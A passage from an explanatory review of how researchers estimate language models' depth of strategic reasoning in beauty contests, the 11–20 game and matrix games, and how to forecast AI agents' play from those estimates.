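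The cognitive hierarchy estimate uses the same likelihood, but τ alone determines the share of each level, which makes the estimate more sensitive to assumptions about noise. When Kader and Lee fitted it to Nagel's human guesses for p = 2/3, they got a τ of 0.00, with an interval from 0 to 1.09. Camerer and colleagues had estimated 1.1 from the same experiment. Values of τ are therefore comparable only if the same method produced them.

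### Four sets of measurements

The October 2025 version of Kader and Lee's study covers three standard models (GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash) and three reasoning models (o1-preview, Claude 4 Sonnet in thinking mode and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking). Each model gave 100 responses in every game it played. In the beauty contest with 11 players and p = 2/3, the estimates of τ ranged from 0.86 for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 4.42 for o1-preview. The estimate for Claude 4 Sonnet was 4.00, but its interval ran from 0.00 to 4.23, so even 100 responses don't guarantee a precise estimate.

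Lu (2025), in *Game-theory behaviour of large language models*, also used the beauty contest with several types of language-model agent and found levels between 0 and 1, lower than those found for humans in earlier experiments.

*CHBench* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025) used matrix games instead, in which a table lists the payoffs for each pair of actions. Six standard language models played four classic games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, and 11 randomly generated ones. In the basic version, their average levels ranged from 0.66 to 1.13 under a level-k model and from 0.44 to 1.25 under cognitive hierarchy. The ranking also changed, with Llama 3.1 70B highest under level-k but well behind GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro under cognitive hierarchy.

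*LLM Strategic Reasoning* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) reports the widest range of τ estimates, from 0 to 4.74. It evaluates 22 models on 13 matrix games, with 30 trials per game. It combines cognitive hierarchy with quantal response. A player who takes k steps responds to payoffs with precision γ × k, so deeper thinkers also make fewer mistakes.

| | Models | Games | Estimated average level |
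|---|---|---|---|
| Kader and Lee | 3 standard, 3 reasoning | Beauty contest (p = 2/3, 11 players) | 0.86 to 4.42 |
| Lu | Several types of agent | Beauty contest | 0 to 1 |
| Liu and colleagues | 6 standard | 15 matrix games | 0.44 to 1.25 |
| Jia and colleagues | 22, standard and reasoning | 13 matrix games | 0 to 4.74 |

The matrix-game estimates are harder to interpret than the others. When a player has two actions, that player's data reduce to one number, the frequency of the first action. The level-k model that Liu and colleagues fit has six free parameters per player (three shares and three error rates), and the one Jia and colleagues fit has two. Many combinations of parameters can reproduce a single frequency equally well, so the reported level depends partly on where the fitting software stops. Five AI models in the study by Jia and colleagues share a τ of exactly 4.225 in one game,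 probably because all five made the same choice in every trial.

Some of these games also fail the distinguishability test. Jia and colleagues' example of a mixed-motive game is an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, in which a player at any level from 1 up should defect. The estimate for o1-preview in the basic mixed-motive game is only 0.143, but an agent that understood the game perfectly and chose to cooperate would get a similar estimate.

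A high score can be just as misleading. Jia and colleagues read the reasoning that accompanied the choices and found that o1-preview nearly always picked the action with the best worst-case outcome. This is the maxmin rule, one of the candidates for level-0 play, and it requires no prediction of what the opponent will do. Yet it gave o1-preview a τ of 4.74 in the basic competitive game, the highest in the study.

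### Why the measurements disagree

The studies disagree partly because they tested different models. Liu and colleagues tested no reasoning models, while the highest estimates in the other two multi-game studies are for o1-preview, a reasoning model. Kader and Lee found that reasoning models averaged at least one to two levels higher than standard models in the basic beauty contest. Even the newest model they tested dates from May 2025, so the absolute levels are a poor guide to current agents.

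The prompts differed in how much reasoning they allowed. Liu and colleagues told the models to return only a single number, so the models couldn't work through the steps in writing. But written reasoning doesn't always help. When Jia and colleagues asked models to reason step by step in a competitive game, the estimate rose most for Claude 3 Opus and fell most for GPT-4o, which had wrongly assumed that its opponent only wanted to hurt it.

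Kader and Lee let the models reason but told each one to act as a human decision maker. A capable model might have followed that instruction by imitating an average person. Their prompt for the basic beauty contest also includes a worked example in which the average is 50 and the target is two thirds of it. This is the level-1 calculation, so a model could complete the first step of reasoning by copying the example.

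The estimated level also depends on the anchor, the starting guess from which steps are counted. The largest model Teo tested, with 32 billion parameters, guessed 44.44 at every temperature, with almost no variation. That is less than a third of one step down from 50, but exactly two steps down from 100, because 100 × (2/3)² ≈ 44.44.

Estimates of GPT-4o's level vary widely with these differences. Liu and colleagues estimated it at 1.10 or 1.25, depending on the model they fitted, and Jia and colleagues at between 0.14 and 3.59, depending on the game. In *Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames*, Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025) had GPT-4o play 25 rounds of a two-player beauty contest and used the formula 50p^k to convert its average guess of 11.2 into a level of 3.69.

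That formula fails with two players, where every level from 1 up should name 0. None of the language models in their experiment ever named 0, whereas about 10% of the students and 36% of the professionals did in the human experiment they copied. GPT-4o's estimated level of 3.69 therefore reflects how low its guesses were and is little evidence of how many steps of reasoning it took. Trencsenyi and colleagues also counted the layers of belief in each model's written reasoning. The average was 2.27 for GPT-4o and 2.17 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, although Haiku's guesses put it at level 1.28.

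### One model sampled many times

One hundred answers from a single language model all come from one player, so the share of answers at each level estimates how likely that model's next answer is to be at that level, not how common the level is among different players. Collecting more answers makes these estimates more precise but provides no evidence about other models.

Teo found that each model's guesses clustered at one or two numbers, while human guesses spread over several levels. Raising the temperature only widened these clusters. Pooling different set-ups raised a measure of relative spread from 0.109 to 0.179, closer to the human value of 0.200.

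Cognitive hierarchy may forecast a single agent poorly because its Poisson formula describes a population with one most common depth and fewer players on either side, and one model's answers may not follow that pattern. In one of Kader and Lee's games, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking gave many answers at high levels and many at low ones, with a gap in between. The level-k fit ranked it as the most sophisticated model in that game, but cognitive hierarchy gave it a τ of only 1.00. Kader and Lee attribute the low τ to the Poisson formula, which can't produce two peaks. For a single agent, it is safer to estimate the share of answers at each level separately.

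A forecaster who expects to meet many different agents, for example in an online market, needs a population model. Building one requires estimating shares separately for each type of agent and weighting them by how common each type is, because many samples from one model don't represent the whole population.

### Whether a level carries over to another game

Georganas, Healy and Weber showed in *On the persistence of strategic sophistication* (2015) that people's depth of reasoning can differ from game to game. Kader and Lee's data allow a similar comparison for language models because the same models played several games.

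In their guessing game, each of two players has a personal range of allowed numbers and a personal multiplier, and earns more the closer their number is to the multiplier times the opponent's number. In the 11–20 game, two players each name a whole number from 11 to 20 and receive that many points, plus 20 more for naming exactly one less than the opponent. The anchor is 20, so level 1 names 19, level 2 names 18, and so on. The estimates of τ were:

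| | Beauty contest, p = 2/3 | Beauty contest, p = 4/3 | Guessing game | 11–20 game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.39 | 0.00 | – | 0.91 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.87 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.00 | – | 0.00 |
| o1-preview | 4.42 | 0.95 | 2.84 | 1.21 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking | 4.00 | 0.00 | 1.94 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2.46 | 0.00 | 1.51 | 1.00 |
| Human subjects | 0.00 | 0.36 | 1.78 | 3.14 |

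No model has a stable level across the games. The models' ranking is only a little more stable. In every column, o1-preview ranks first among the models, but Claude 4 Sonnet falls from second in the standard beauty contest to joint last in the 11–20 game. The human subjects go from the bottom of the table to the top, but different people played each game, so their figures can't be used to tell whether an individual's level carries over from one game to another.

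These gaps would make a forecast badly wrong. With a τ of 4.42, o1-preview should be at step 0 only about 1% of the time, but the τ of 1.21 that fits its play in the 11–20 game implies about 30%. A forecaster who used 4.42 for that game would have greatly underestimated how often o1-preview answers at step 0.

The scores may partly reflect the payoffs rather than the agent's ability. In the 11–20 game, each step down gives up a guaranteed point for a chance at the bonus. Kader and Lee also tried a version in which every number below 20 earns the same 17 points, so going below 19 gives up no more points. In that version, Claude 4 Sonnet's estimated level rose from 0.00 to 1.64 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's from 1.00 to 1.89.

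When Liu and colleagues describe levels as consistent, they mean across opponents, not across games. In their basic experiment, the prompt neither identified the opponent nor showed its earlier moves, so the models had no information about the opponent to respond to, and consistency was close to guaranteed.

Levels may carry over better between games of the same type. In the study by Jia and colleagues, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored between 0.08 and 1.20 in three competitive games and between 3.55 and 4.23 in three cooperative ones. o1-preview scored above 3 in all the competitive games and below 1.5 in all the mixed-motive ones. But the problems with matrix-game estimates apply here too, and GPT-4o's scores in the cooperative games were scattered. Still, it makes sense to choose a test game of the same type as the game being forecast.

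The forecaster can check whether an agent's level carries over by collecting its choices in two games and fitting them twice, once with the same level shares for both games and once with separate shares for each. Separate shares always fit at least as well because they add free parameters. If they fit much better, the agent has no single level to carry over, and the forecaster should give more weight to data from the game that is more similar to the one being forecast.

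### Recall or computation

Many textbooks and articles discuss beauty contests and prisoner's dilemmas, so a language model may have memorised what people or theorists choose in them. This would explain why measured levels vary so much between games. Teo argues that models retrieve a level associated with the type of game rather than compute one from the game's details. His evidence comes from a single family of standard models, and he notes that it describes their behaviour, not their internal workings.

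One way to test for recall is to use games that nobody has written about. In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) generated random payoff tables for games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. They asked Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small model, for both players' equilibrium probabilities. An answer passed if the players could gain little by deviating from it. In matching pennies, for example, where the equilibrium is to show heads half the time, any frequency between 30% and 70% would pass against an opponent playing 50:50. The model had four attempts at each game, and its best attempt counted.

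| | 2×2 games | 3×3 games | 5×5 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without extra training | 34% | 18% | 2% |
| All actions equally likely | 18% | 4% | 4% |
| Action with the best worst case | 72% | 74% | 28% |
| Model trained on solved 2×2 and 3×3 games | 100% | 97% | 61% |

The same model did well on named textbook games. On random games, without training, it did worse than a simple worst-case rule, and showing it three solved examples cut its success on 2×2 games from 34% to 10%. Nie and colleagues conclude that its success on the named games came from memory. Their experiment tests whether a model can compute an equilibrium, which a level-2 player doesn't need to do, and the strict answer format left the model little room to work out its answer. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, produced a valid answer only 8% of the time, so its near-zero score is almost no evidence of how well it reasons.

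The bottom row of the table is evidence that language models can learn to compute. After training on small games, the model solved most 5×5 games, a size not included in its training. Nie and colleagues also expanded 3×3 games to 12×12 by adding actions that no sensible player would choose. The trained model solved about 95% of these, compared with about 1% of ordinary 12×12 games, so it could apparently discard the useless actions.

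A second way to test for recall is to change the payoffs of a familiar game. *Large Language Models Playing Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium Games* (2024), an early example, doubled the payoff for beating rock with paper in rock-paper-scissors. The equilibrium is then to play scissors half the time, but the model responded much as it had to the ordinary game.

Bin Tareaf made a similar change to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split of 100 points and the other accepts or rejects it. Normally both get nothing after a rejection, but in the altered version the responder gets 40 points for rejecting, and so should reject any offer below 40. Bin Tareaf presented a fixed series of offers from 10 to 50 points. Of the twelve models, only the one trained for reasoning switched from rejecting to accepting at the right point. Two others moved their switching point part of the way towards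 40, and two moved it in the wrong direction. The study tested only one reasoning model, but the result fits the view that reasoning training helps a model follow the payoffs it is given.

Kader and Lee's beauty contest with p = 4/3 is another altered game, since the best guesses now rise from 50 towards 100. The estimates for all the models fell sharply, and Kader and Lee suggest that the models had mostly seen versions in which the numbers go down. But low human estimates weaken the case that the models relied on recall. Human subjects scored only 0.36 in the same game, and an earlier human experiment with a multiplier of 1.3 gave an estimate of 0. The models had also answered the best-reply questions for this version correctly, so they could take a single step when told what the others had chosen.

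In Kader and Lee's study, the guessing game gives the best evidence that models compute their choices rather than recall them. Suppose one player may choose from 100 to 900 with a multiplier of 0.5, and the opponent from 100 to 500 with a multiplier of 1.5. The first player's choices at levels 0 to 5 are 500, 150, 250, 112.5, 187.5 and 100. To produce this sequence, a model has to alternate between the two players' positions and apply both sets of limits, rather than multiply by the same fraction each time. o1-preview chose the equilibrium number more often than human subjects did in 12 of 16 such games, and Claude 4 Sonnet did so in 10. The games and their solutions come from a well-known experiment published in 2006, so the models could have recalled them, but this is much less likely than in the beauty contest.

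The two-player beauty contest provides similar evidence. In Kader and Lee's version, almost all of o1-preview's answers were consistent with the correct choice of 0. Models that had memorised the usual procedure would name numbers like 22 or 15, as the standard models tested by Trencsenyi and colleagues tended to do.

*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) accepts that reasoning models compute, but argues that their depth of reasoning is limited by their computing budget, the length of text they can handle and the patterns in their training data, whereas a person's is limited by working memory and attention. If so, a forecaster should measure an agent's level at the reasoning budget it will have in deployment.

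The evidence suggests that standard models answering without written reasoning rely heavily on recall, and that reasoning models do at least some real computation, though unevenly. This difference matters most when forecasting play in an unfamiliar game. A remembered answer can make an agent very predictable in the original game without helping to predict its play in others, so a high level in the standard beauty contest should count for little on its own.

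Written reasoning can help separate the two. Zhang and Sarkar tested four models from 2026 and had another language model extract the intermediate numbers from each model's reasoning, without showing it the opponent's level or the final choice. They could then compare these numbers with the correct sequence of best responses. An agent that names the right number after the right intermediate steps has probably computed it, although written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer.

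When an agent's reasoning is hidden, the forecaster can reverse a rule to check whether the agent is replaying a familiar game. One of Bin Tareaf's altered games pays the bonus in the 11–20 game for going above the opponent instead of below. Reasoning that starts from 20 should stay there at every level, because no player can go higher. This version therefore can't measure depth, but an agent that still names 18 or 19 is probably replaying the original game.

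## What the agent believes about its opponent and whether it acts on that belief

An agent's action alone can't show what it believed about its opponent or whether it acted on that belief. In an example from Gill and Rosokha's *Identifying Level-k Reasoning in Repeated Games* (2026), two players always defect in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, one because she thinks her opponents pick strategies at random (a level-1 belief) and the other because she expects her opponents to always defect (a level-2 belief). In another game, the same two beliefs could lead to different actions. Gill and Rosokha therefore asked their 394 student subjects for beliefs as well as strategies.

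This kind of check is easier with language models, because a forecaster can change the information the agent has about its opponent and rerun the same game.

### Changing who the opponent is

*LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) gave the two-thirds beauty contest to 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Three prompts differed only in whether they described the opponents as humans, "other AI models" or "AI models like you". Each model answered each prompt 50 times, for 4,200 trials in all.

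In 21 of the models, the median guess was clearly lower against AI models than against humans, and it did not rise again when the prompt added "like you". The median model in this group guessed 20 against humans and 0 against other AI models. But only 12 of the 21 had a median of exactly 0 against AI models, and the rest lowered their guesses by varying amounts. The median guesses of six models show the range:

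| | Against humans | Against other AI models | Against AI models "like you" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.8 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 9 | 7.5 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 15 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku all look like level-2 players against humans but play very differently against AI opponents, so a forecaster who tested them only against humans would wrongly expect them to play alike. GPT-5 can evidently reason all the way to 0, and it stops at 22 against humans because it expects them to stop early. Claude 3.5 Haiku may be unable to reason past level 2, or it may be repeating a familiar answer.

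Kim interprets the lower guesses as self-awareness. A model could also guess lower just because it has learned that computers calculate better than people, but a forecaster needs to know only that the guesses change. *LLMs as Strategic Agents* (2025) reports a similar difference in other games, where frontier models limited their own depth of reasoning and expected different play from human and artificial opponents. Kim used a single game and one wording of each prompt, so the gaps may differ in size in other settings.

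### One agent, two forecasts

GPT-4.1 is a convenient example because its medians and means differ. Its mean guess was 20.82 against humans and 5.10 against other AI models, where its median was 0. Kim explains that a model's answers often fall into separate groups, with some trials at the equilibrium and others well above it. Suppose, as a simplification, that GPT-4.1 only ever names 22 or 0. The share of 22s is then the mean divided by 22, which gives these forecasts:

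| Opponents named in the prompt | Names 22 | Names 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 95% | 5% |
| Other AI models | 23% | 77% |
| AI models "like you" | 4% | 96% |

A forecaster who used the first row to predict a game against AI models would assign a 5% chance to something that happens about 75% of the time.

Prompts in deployment often won't identify the opponent at all. The forecaster then has to estimate how likely the agent is to assume that it faces an AI. If that probability is 30%, the chance of a 0 is

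0.3 × 77% + 0.7 × 5% ≈ 27%

The average guess would be about 16, but this agent would almost never guess that number. The forecast should therefore list both likely answers with their probabilities instead of an average. Asking the agent in test runs who it thinks its opponents are would help replace the assumed 30% with a measured figure.

### Whether agents judge people accurately

*Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) had five models play 16 settings from published beauty-contest experiments, with the original human participants described to them as their opponents. In most settings where the average human guess had been published, the models guessed lower. The paper concludes that language models see their opponents as more sophisticated than human players do.

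A good guess should be below the human average, so that comparison does not show whether the models predicted people's guesses correctly. The right benchmark is the human average multiplied by the target fraction p, which is approximately the number that would have won. The next table compares the models' guesses with this benchmark for the four settings with 18 players and a published average.

| Opponents described | Human average | Winning number | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
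|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates, p = 1/2 | 27.1 | 13.5 | 12.7 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| Undergraduates, p = 2/3 | 36.7 | 24.5 | 16.2 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| First-year economics students, p = 2/3 | 29.3 | 19.5 | 20.6 | 26.1 | 23.7 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
| Game theory conference, p = 2/3 | 19.0 | 12.7 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 21.6 | 7.4 | 0.7 |

Eleven of the 20 average guesses are below the winning number and nine are above it. Llama 4 Maverick guessed too low, overrating people's reasoning, in all four settings, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in three. Both GPT-4o models guessed too high in three. Only some models tend to overrate human reasoning, so a forecaster has to measure this tendency for the agent they want to predict.

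The prompts also make it hard to interpret these guesses as beliefs. Each prompt described the model as having the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as its opponents, so the model could have guessed low or high because it was playing a student. Kim's prompts gave the models no such role.

Small details in the description of the opponent had large effects. With p at 2/3, Gemini 2.5 Flash guessed 24.9 on average against people with low scores on the cognitive reflection test (a short quiz whose obvious answers are wrong) and 0.4 against people with high scores. In a three-player game with p at 0.7, it guessed 0.04 against "individuals experiencing neither anger nor sadness", a phrase with no information about skill. Rewriting the prompt with synonyms raised GPT-4o mini's average guess against undergraduates from 22.2 to 33.5 and lowered Gemini's from 14.9 to 7.5. The order of the settings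 mostly stayed the same, so a forecaster can trust the direction of such an effect more than its size. A forecaster who needs an actual number should describe the opponent in the test prompt with the same words the agent will see in deployment.

People also change their play when they know they face an AI. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, had 72 students play a three-player beauty contest for £3, once against other students and once against ChatGPT and Claude. The average guess fell from 29 against students to 23 against the models, and the share of students who chose 0 rose from 4.2% to 15.3%. Of the 11 students who chose 0 against the models, six said the models could reason their way to 0, and four expected the models to cooperate by choosing 0 and sharing the prize.

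Some of the drop may come from practice, because every student played against people first. In the three sessions where students had already played other versions of the game, the averages differed by 4.1 points, which was not statistically significant.

The students were wrong about their opponents, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, which had both chosen 50. The mistake did not make them lose, because any number below 50 wins against two players at 50. Even 0 wins, because it makes the target 22.2, which is closer to 0 than to 50. Good results in a game are therefore poor evidence that a player judged the opponent correctly.

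The relevant human data for an AI agent that plays against people come from people who knew they were playing an AI. An agent that relied on the older experiments would expect guesses that were too high. If the agent corrects for this, its opponents may adjust too, which makes their guesses harder to forecast precisely.

### Levels that depend on stakes and beliefs

The economists Larbi Alaoui and Antonio Penta developed a theory of why the same player may reason to different levels in different situations. Gill and Rosokha describe it as a model of endogenous depth of reasoning, which means it explains a player's depth instead of taking it as given. In this theory, a player acts as if weighing the value of each further step of reasoning against the effort it takes. Higher stakes raise the value, and greater skill reduces the effort. The player stops reasoning when the next step is no longer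 worth the effort, and this sets the deepest level the player works out.

The player may still choose to act at a lower level. Someone who expects the opponent to stop after one step does best by taking two, however many more steps they could manage. In simplified form:

level played = the smaller of own depth and (opponent's expected level + 1)

Suppose the first step takes 1 point of effort, the second takes 2 points, and so on. If each step is worth 3.5 points, the player stops after three steps. If higher stakes make each step worth 7.5 points, the player stops after seven.

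| Value of each step | Own depth | Level played if the opponent is expected at level 1 | Level played if the opponent is expected at level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 points | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 7.5 points | 7 | 2 | 6 |

In the third column, the player's low opinion of the opponent sets the level, so higher stakes matter only if the player thinks they will also make the opponent reason further. An estimated level is therefore a lower limit on how deeply an agent can reason. Testing the agent against an opponent that it believes reasons deeply gives a better idea of its own depth.

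Kim's results fit this theory's account of beliefs. GPT-5's ability did not change between prompts, so its move from 22 to 0 must come from what it expected of its opponents. There is less evidence on stakes. Neither Kim nor Alekseenko and colleagues mentioned the size of a prize in their prompts. Kader and Lee found higher levels in some models when undercutting the opponent cost less, but a lower cost would also change the choices of an agent that had already worked out every step. For a language model, the difficulty of reasoning one step further may depend mostly on its reasoning budget, which the developer sets. A forecaster can vary the budget, the stakes and the opponent one at a time to see which changes the level.

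### Working out an opponent's level from past play

A deployed agent often has a record of its opponent's past moves instead of a description of the opponent. Zhang and Sarkar compared the two situations using their four games and opponents at levels 0 to 9. In one condition, the prompt described the opponent's level. In the other, the model could look up 30 of the opponent's past actions and had to work out the level itself. The four models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro.

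Zhang and Sarkar generated the histories with the quantal response rule, so the opponents sometimes made mistakes. They counted an answer as correct if it was the best response to the action that the opponent's level prescribes, which is also the most likely action in the history. The table gives the four models' average accuracy on the least noisy histories, with the lowest and highest in brackets. The last column, calculated from the published payoffs and sampling rule, gives the score of a player who knew exactly how often the opponent chose each action and always picked the reply with the highest expected payoff.

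| | Prompt describes the level | Model infers it from 30 actions | Perfect reply to the noisy opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 game | 80% (49–91%) | 86% (81–91%) | 80% |
| Ring 11–20 | 71% (41–87%) | 62% (55–66%) | 44% |
| All-pay auction | 81% (54–93%) | 14% (10–18%) | 10% |
| Nash demand game | 77% (49–88%) | 2% (1–3%) | 0% |

Zhang and Sarkar conclude that inferring an opponent's level sharply reduces accuracy in some games. However, the last column shows that a perfect reply would also have scored badly in those games, which suggests a different explanation.

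In the Nash demand game, where two players claim shares of a prize of 20, a level-1 opponent should demand 19. In the histories, it demands 19 only about 41% of the time and usually a little less otherwise. The scored answer of 18 earns nothing when the opponent demands 18 and almost nothing when the opponent demands less, so it earns about 5.9 on average, while demanding 15 earns about 10.5.

In the all-pay auction, the best bid against an opponent at any level from 1 to 8 is one higher than the scored answer, because the extra point protects against an occasional high bid. A perfect player would therefore match the scored answer only 10% of the time but come within one level of it 90% of the time. The models came within one level in 78% to 90% of trials.

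The same problem affects a result in the modified 11–20 game. Against level-9 opponents, the models usually identified the opponent's likely action but named 70 in 64 of 80 trials. Zhang and Sarkar describe this as falling back to the level-0 action. But these opponents name the expected 52 only about 76% of the time, so naming 50, the answer scored as correct, earns about 68 on average, while naming 70 guarantees 70.

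These calculations don't prove that the models worked out expected payoffs. In Ring 11–20, the models gave the answer scored as correct more often than a perfect player would, so in some trials they probably replied to the opponent's most common number and ignored its mistakes. A level-2 opponent names 14 about 67% of the time, and the answer scored as correct is 11. That answer earns about 17.7 on average, while naming 20 earns at least 20. To forecast an agent that sees its opponent's record, we need to know whether it replies to the most common action or to the whole spread of actions, which we could find out from games where the two replies differ.

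Zhang and Sarkar also checked how often a model's reasoning included the possibility that the opponent might be thinking about the model's own choice. The share ranged from 6% of trials for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 66% for DeepSeek v4 Pro. All four models were more accurate in those trials, with DeepSeek scoring 21% compared with 10% otherwise. But such statements may partly reflect which method a model used, because reasoning in levels tends to produce the scored answer and averaging over the opponent's record often doesn't. The pattern also doesn't hold across models, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the fewest such statements and was the most accurate overall.

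### Whether the action follows from the belief

Zhang and Sarkar found that when the prompt described the opponent's level, the models' actions almost always matched the beliefs in their written reasoning, even when those beliefs were wrong. Above level 4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to play one level too low. It worked out each best response correctly but stopped one step early and acted on the result. *LLMs as Strategic Agents* also found that frontier models chose best responses to their own beliefs.

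People are less consistent. Barak and Costa-Gomes asked their students to predict the other participants' guesses and compared these predictions with the students' own choices in a two-player contest. Only 17 of the 72 students made a choice that was plausibly a best response to their own prediction. When the students saw the numbers chosen by eight opponents, 59 of the 72 gave the best response. Most of the students could therefore calculate a best response but did not choose one based on their own beliefs.

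Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, found a large gap between belief and action in language models too. They studied Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, whose published weights let researchers examine the numbers the models compute internally. In the simplest of their three games, the model repeatedly chooses A or B against an opponent who plays A with a fixed, unknown probability. The prompt lists the payoffs and all previous rounds, and the model must answer with a single letter.

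To estimate the model's belief, Sobotka and colleagues used a probe, a small statistical model that predicts a fact from another model's internal state. They recorded the state at the last token of the prompt, immediately before the model chose its action. For the opponent's strategy, the probe has the form

estimated belief = softmax(W × h + b)

Here h is the list of numbers that makes up the internal state, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. The researchers chose the weights W and b by training the probe on games in which they knew the opponent's true strategy, then tested it on other games. They also asked the models directly for the same information, and the probes were more accurate than the models' answers in four of five tasks.

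An accurate probe does not show that the model uses the information. Sobotka and colleagues trained a second predictor on the raw facts in the prompt, and it predicted the opponent's strategy nearly as well as the probe did. This "belief" may therefore be little more than a count of the opponent's past moves. The second predictor was close to chance at identifying the game's equilibrium, so in that case the models' internal states must have contained the result of some computation.

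Sobotka and colleagues then calculated what each model would have earned by playing the best response to its estimated belief. Suppose the probe gives a 70% chance that the opponent plays A, and the model's payoffs are as follows:

| | Opponent plays A | Opponent plays B | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model plays A | 2 | 9 | 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 9 = 4.1 |
| Model plays B | 5 | 4 | 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 4 = 4.7 |

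The best response is B. A model that gives B a probability of 67% earns an average of 4.5 and so forgoes 0.2 points.

Best-responding to the estimated belief would have improved the payoff in about 95% of games. This figure exaggerates the problem because it includes any improvement, and one is possible in every game where the model gives the worse action some probability. The size of the loss is more informative. Llama 3.1 70B achieved 34.4% of the possible gain over random choice, the same share a player would get by choosing the better action about 67% of the time in games with equal stakes. Best-responding to the estimated belief would have recovered 96.2% of what Llama lost.

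Some of this loss has causes other than failing to use a belief. Sobotka and colleagues drew the payoffs at random, and in half of all such games one action has the higher payoff whatever the opponent does, so the model needs no belief to choose correctly. The models also favoured the letter A. When A was the best response, they often gave it a probability above 90%, but they gave B much less when B was best. Swapping the labels showed that they preferred the letter itself, not the first option. A forecaster can correct for such a bias by testing the agent with both labellings.

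Two further experiments suggest that the estimated beliefs have a limited effect on actions. Changing the model's internal state to represent a different opponent moved its choices in the predicted direction in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. When Sobotka and colleagues added the estimated belief to the prompt, the models' choices changed considerably, but their payoffs did not consistently improve.

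### How beliefs change over a long game

The models also became worse at updating their beliefs. Suppose an opponent is one of two types, which play A 80% and 40% of the time. Each time the opponent plays A, Bayes' rule doubles the odds in favour of the first type:

new odds = old odds × 0.8/0.4

Sobotka and colleagues compared changes in the models' estimated beliefs with those Bayes' rule requires, measuring both in log odds. Early in the game, the two were fairly closely correlated. By round 10, the correlation for the internal beliefs had fallen below half its initial value. It fell that far by the third turn in the two more complex games, a poker variant and a word game with a hidden impostor.

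Llama's updates also became too small. An update half the correct size on the logarithmic scale would raise the odds in the example by a factor of only 1.4 instead of 2. Every prompt contained the full history, but the opponent's first and most recent moves were easier to recover from Llama's internal state than those in the middle. A forecaster who assumes full Bayesian updating will therefore tend to overestimate how quickly the agent reacts late in a game, particularly if the opponent changed its behaviour midway.

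### Why the two studies disagree

Zhang and Sarkar found close agreement between belief and action, whereas Sobotka and colleagues found a wide gap. Their experiments differ in several ways at once:

| | Zhang and Sarkar | Sobotka and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Four from 2026, with reasoning enabled where available | Three open-weight models, the oldest from 2024 |
| Answer format | Written reasoning, then a number | A single letter |
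| Source of the belief | The written reasoning | The internal state, or a separate question |
| Test of the action | Whether it fits the stated belief | How much payoff it forgoes |

The answer format is probably the most important difference. A model that writes "my opponent will name 60" can use this sentence to calculate its reply, so the belief and the action come from the same chain of text. A model that must answer with one letter has to estimate the opponent's strategy, compare the payoffs and choose without writing anything down.

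The newer models may also be better at this. Sobotka and colleagues found that the gap largely closed for GPT-5.4 mini in games with two actions but reopened with three. Neither study changed the answer format while keeping the model and game the same, so we can't say how much each difference contributes. Running the same games with and without written reasoning would show how much the format matters for a particular agent.

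Zhang and Sarkar's method may also overstate the agreement between stated beliefs and actions. They compared levels only in trials where the belief and the action each matched a single level, which leaves out some of the most confused answers. Claude Opus 4.8 extracted the beliefs from the text and may have made mistakes.

### Using written reasoning as evidence

An agent's written reasoning is most useful to a forecaster when the agent writes it before acting and states which action it expects from its opponent. Without that prediction, an explanation may sound strategic but be of little use. In Barak and Costa-Gomes's experiment, before the students played, ChatGPT 3.5 explained that 50 was "likely to be close to the average" and then chose 50, although the best response to that belief is about 33.

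Alekseenko and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the explanations for all 4,000 answers in their main experiment, and it classified 3,977 as strategic. But none of the 500 explanations from the two-player games mentioned that a player who chooses 0 in those games can never lose.

It also matters whether the reasoning comes before or after the guess. Kim asked for the reasoning first so that the models could not choose a number and then justify it. This works for a model that does all its thinking in the visible answer, but a reasoning model may already have chosen a number in its hidden reasoning, so the visible text could still be a justification. Answers to a separate question about beliefs are even weaker evidence, because Sobotka and colleagues found them less accurate than the information inside the model.

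A forecaster can check how far to trust an agent's reasoning by recording how often its action is a best response to its stated belief. Suppose that in test runs this happens 90% of the time, and that the agent expects a level-1 opponent in 70% of runs and a level-2 opponent in 30%. In Ring 11–20, the best responses to these opponents are 14 and 11. If the agent's beliefs carry over to that game, the forecast is

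- 14 with probability 0.9 × 70% = 63%
- 11 with probability 0.9 × 30% = 27%
- some other number with probability 10%

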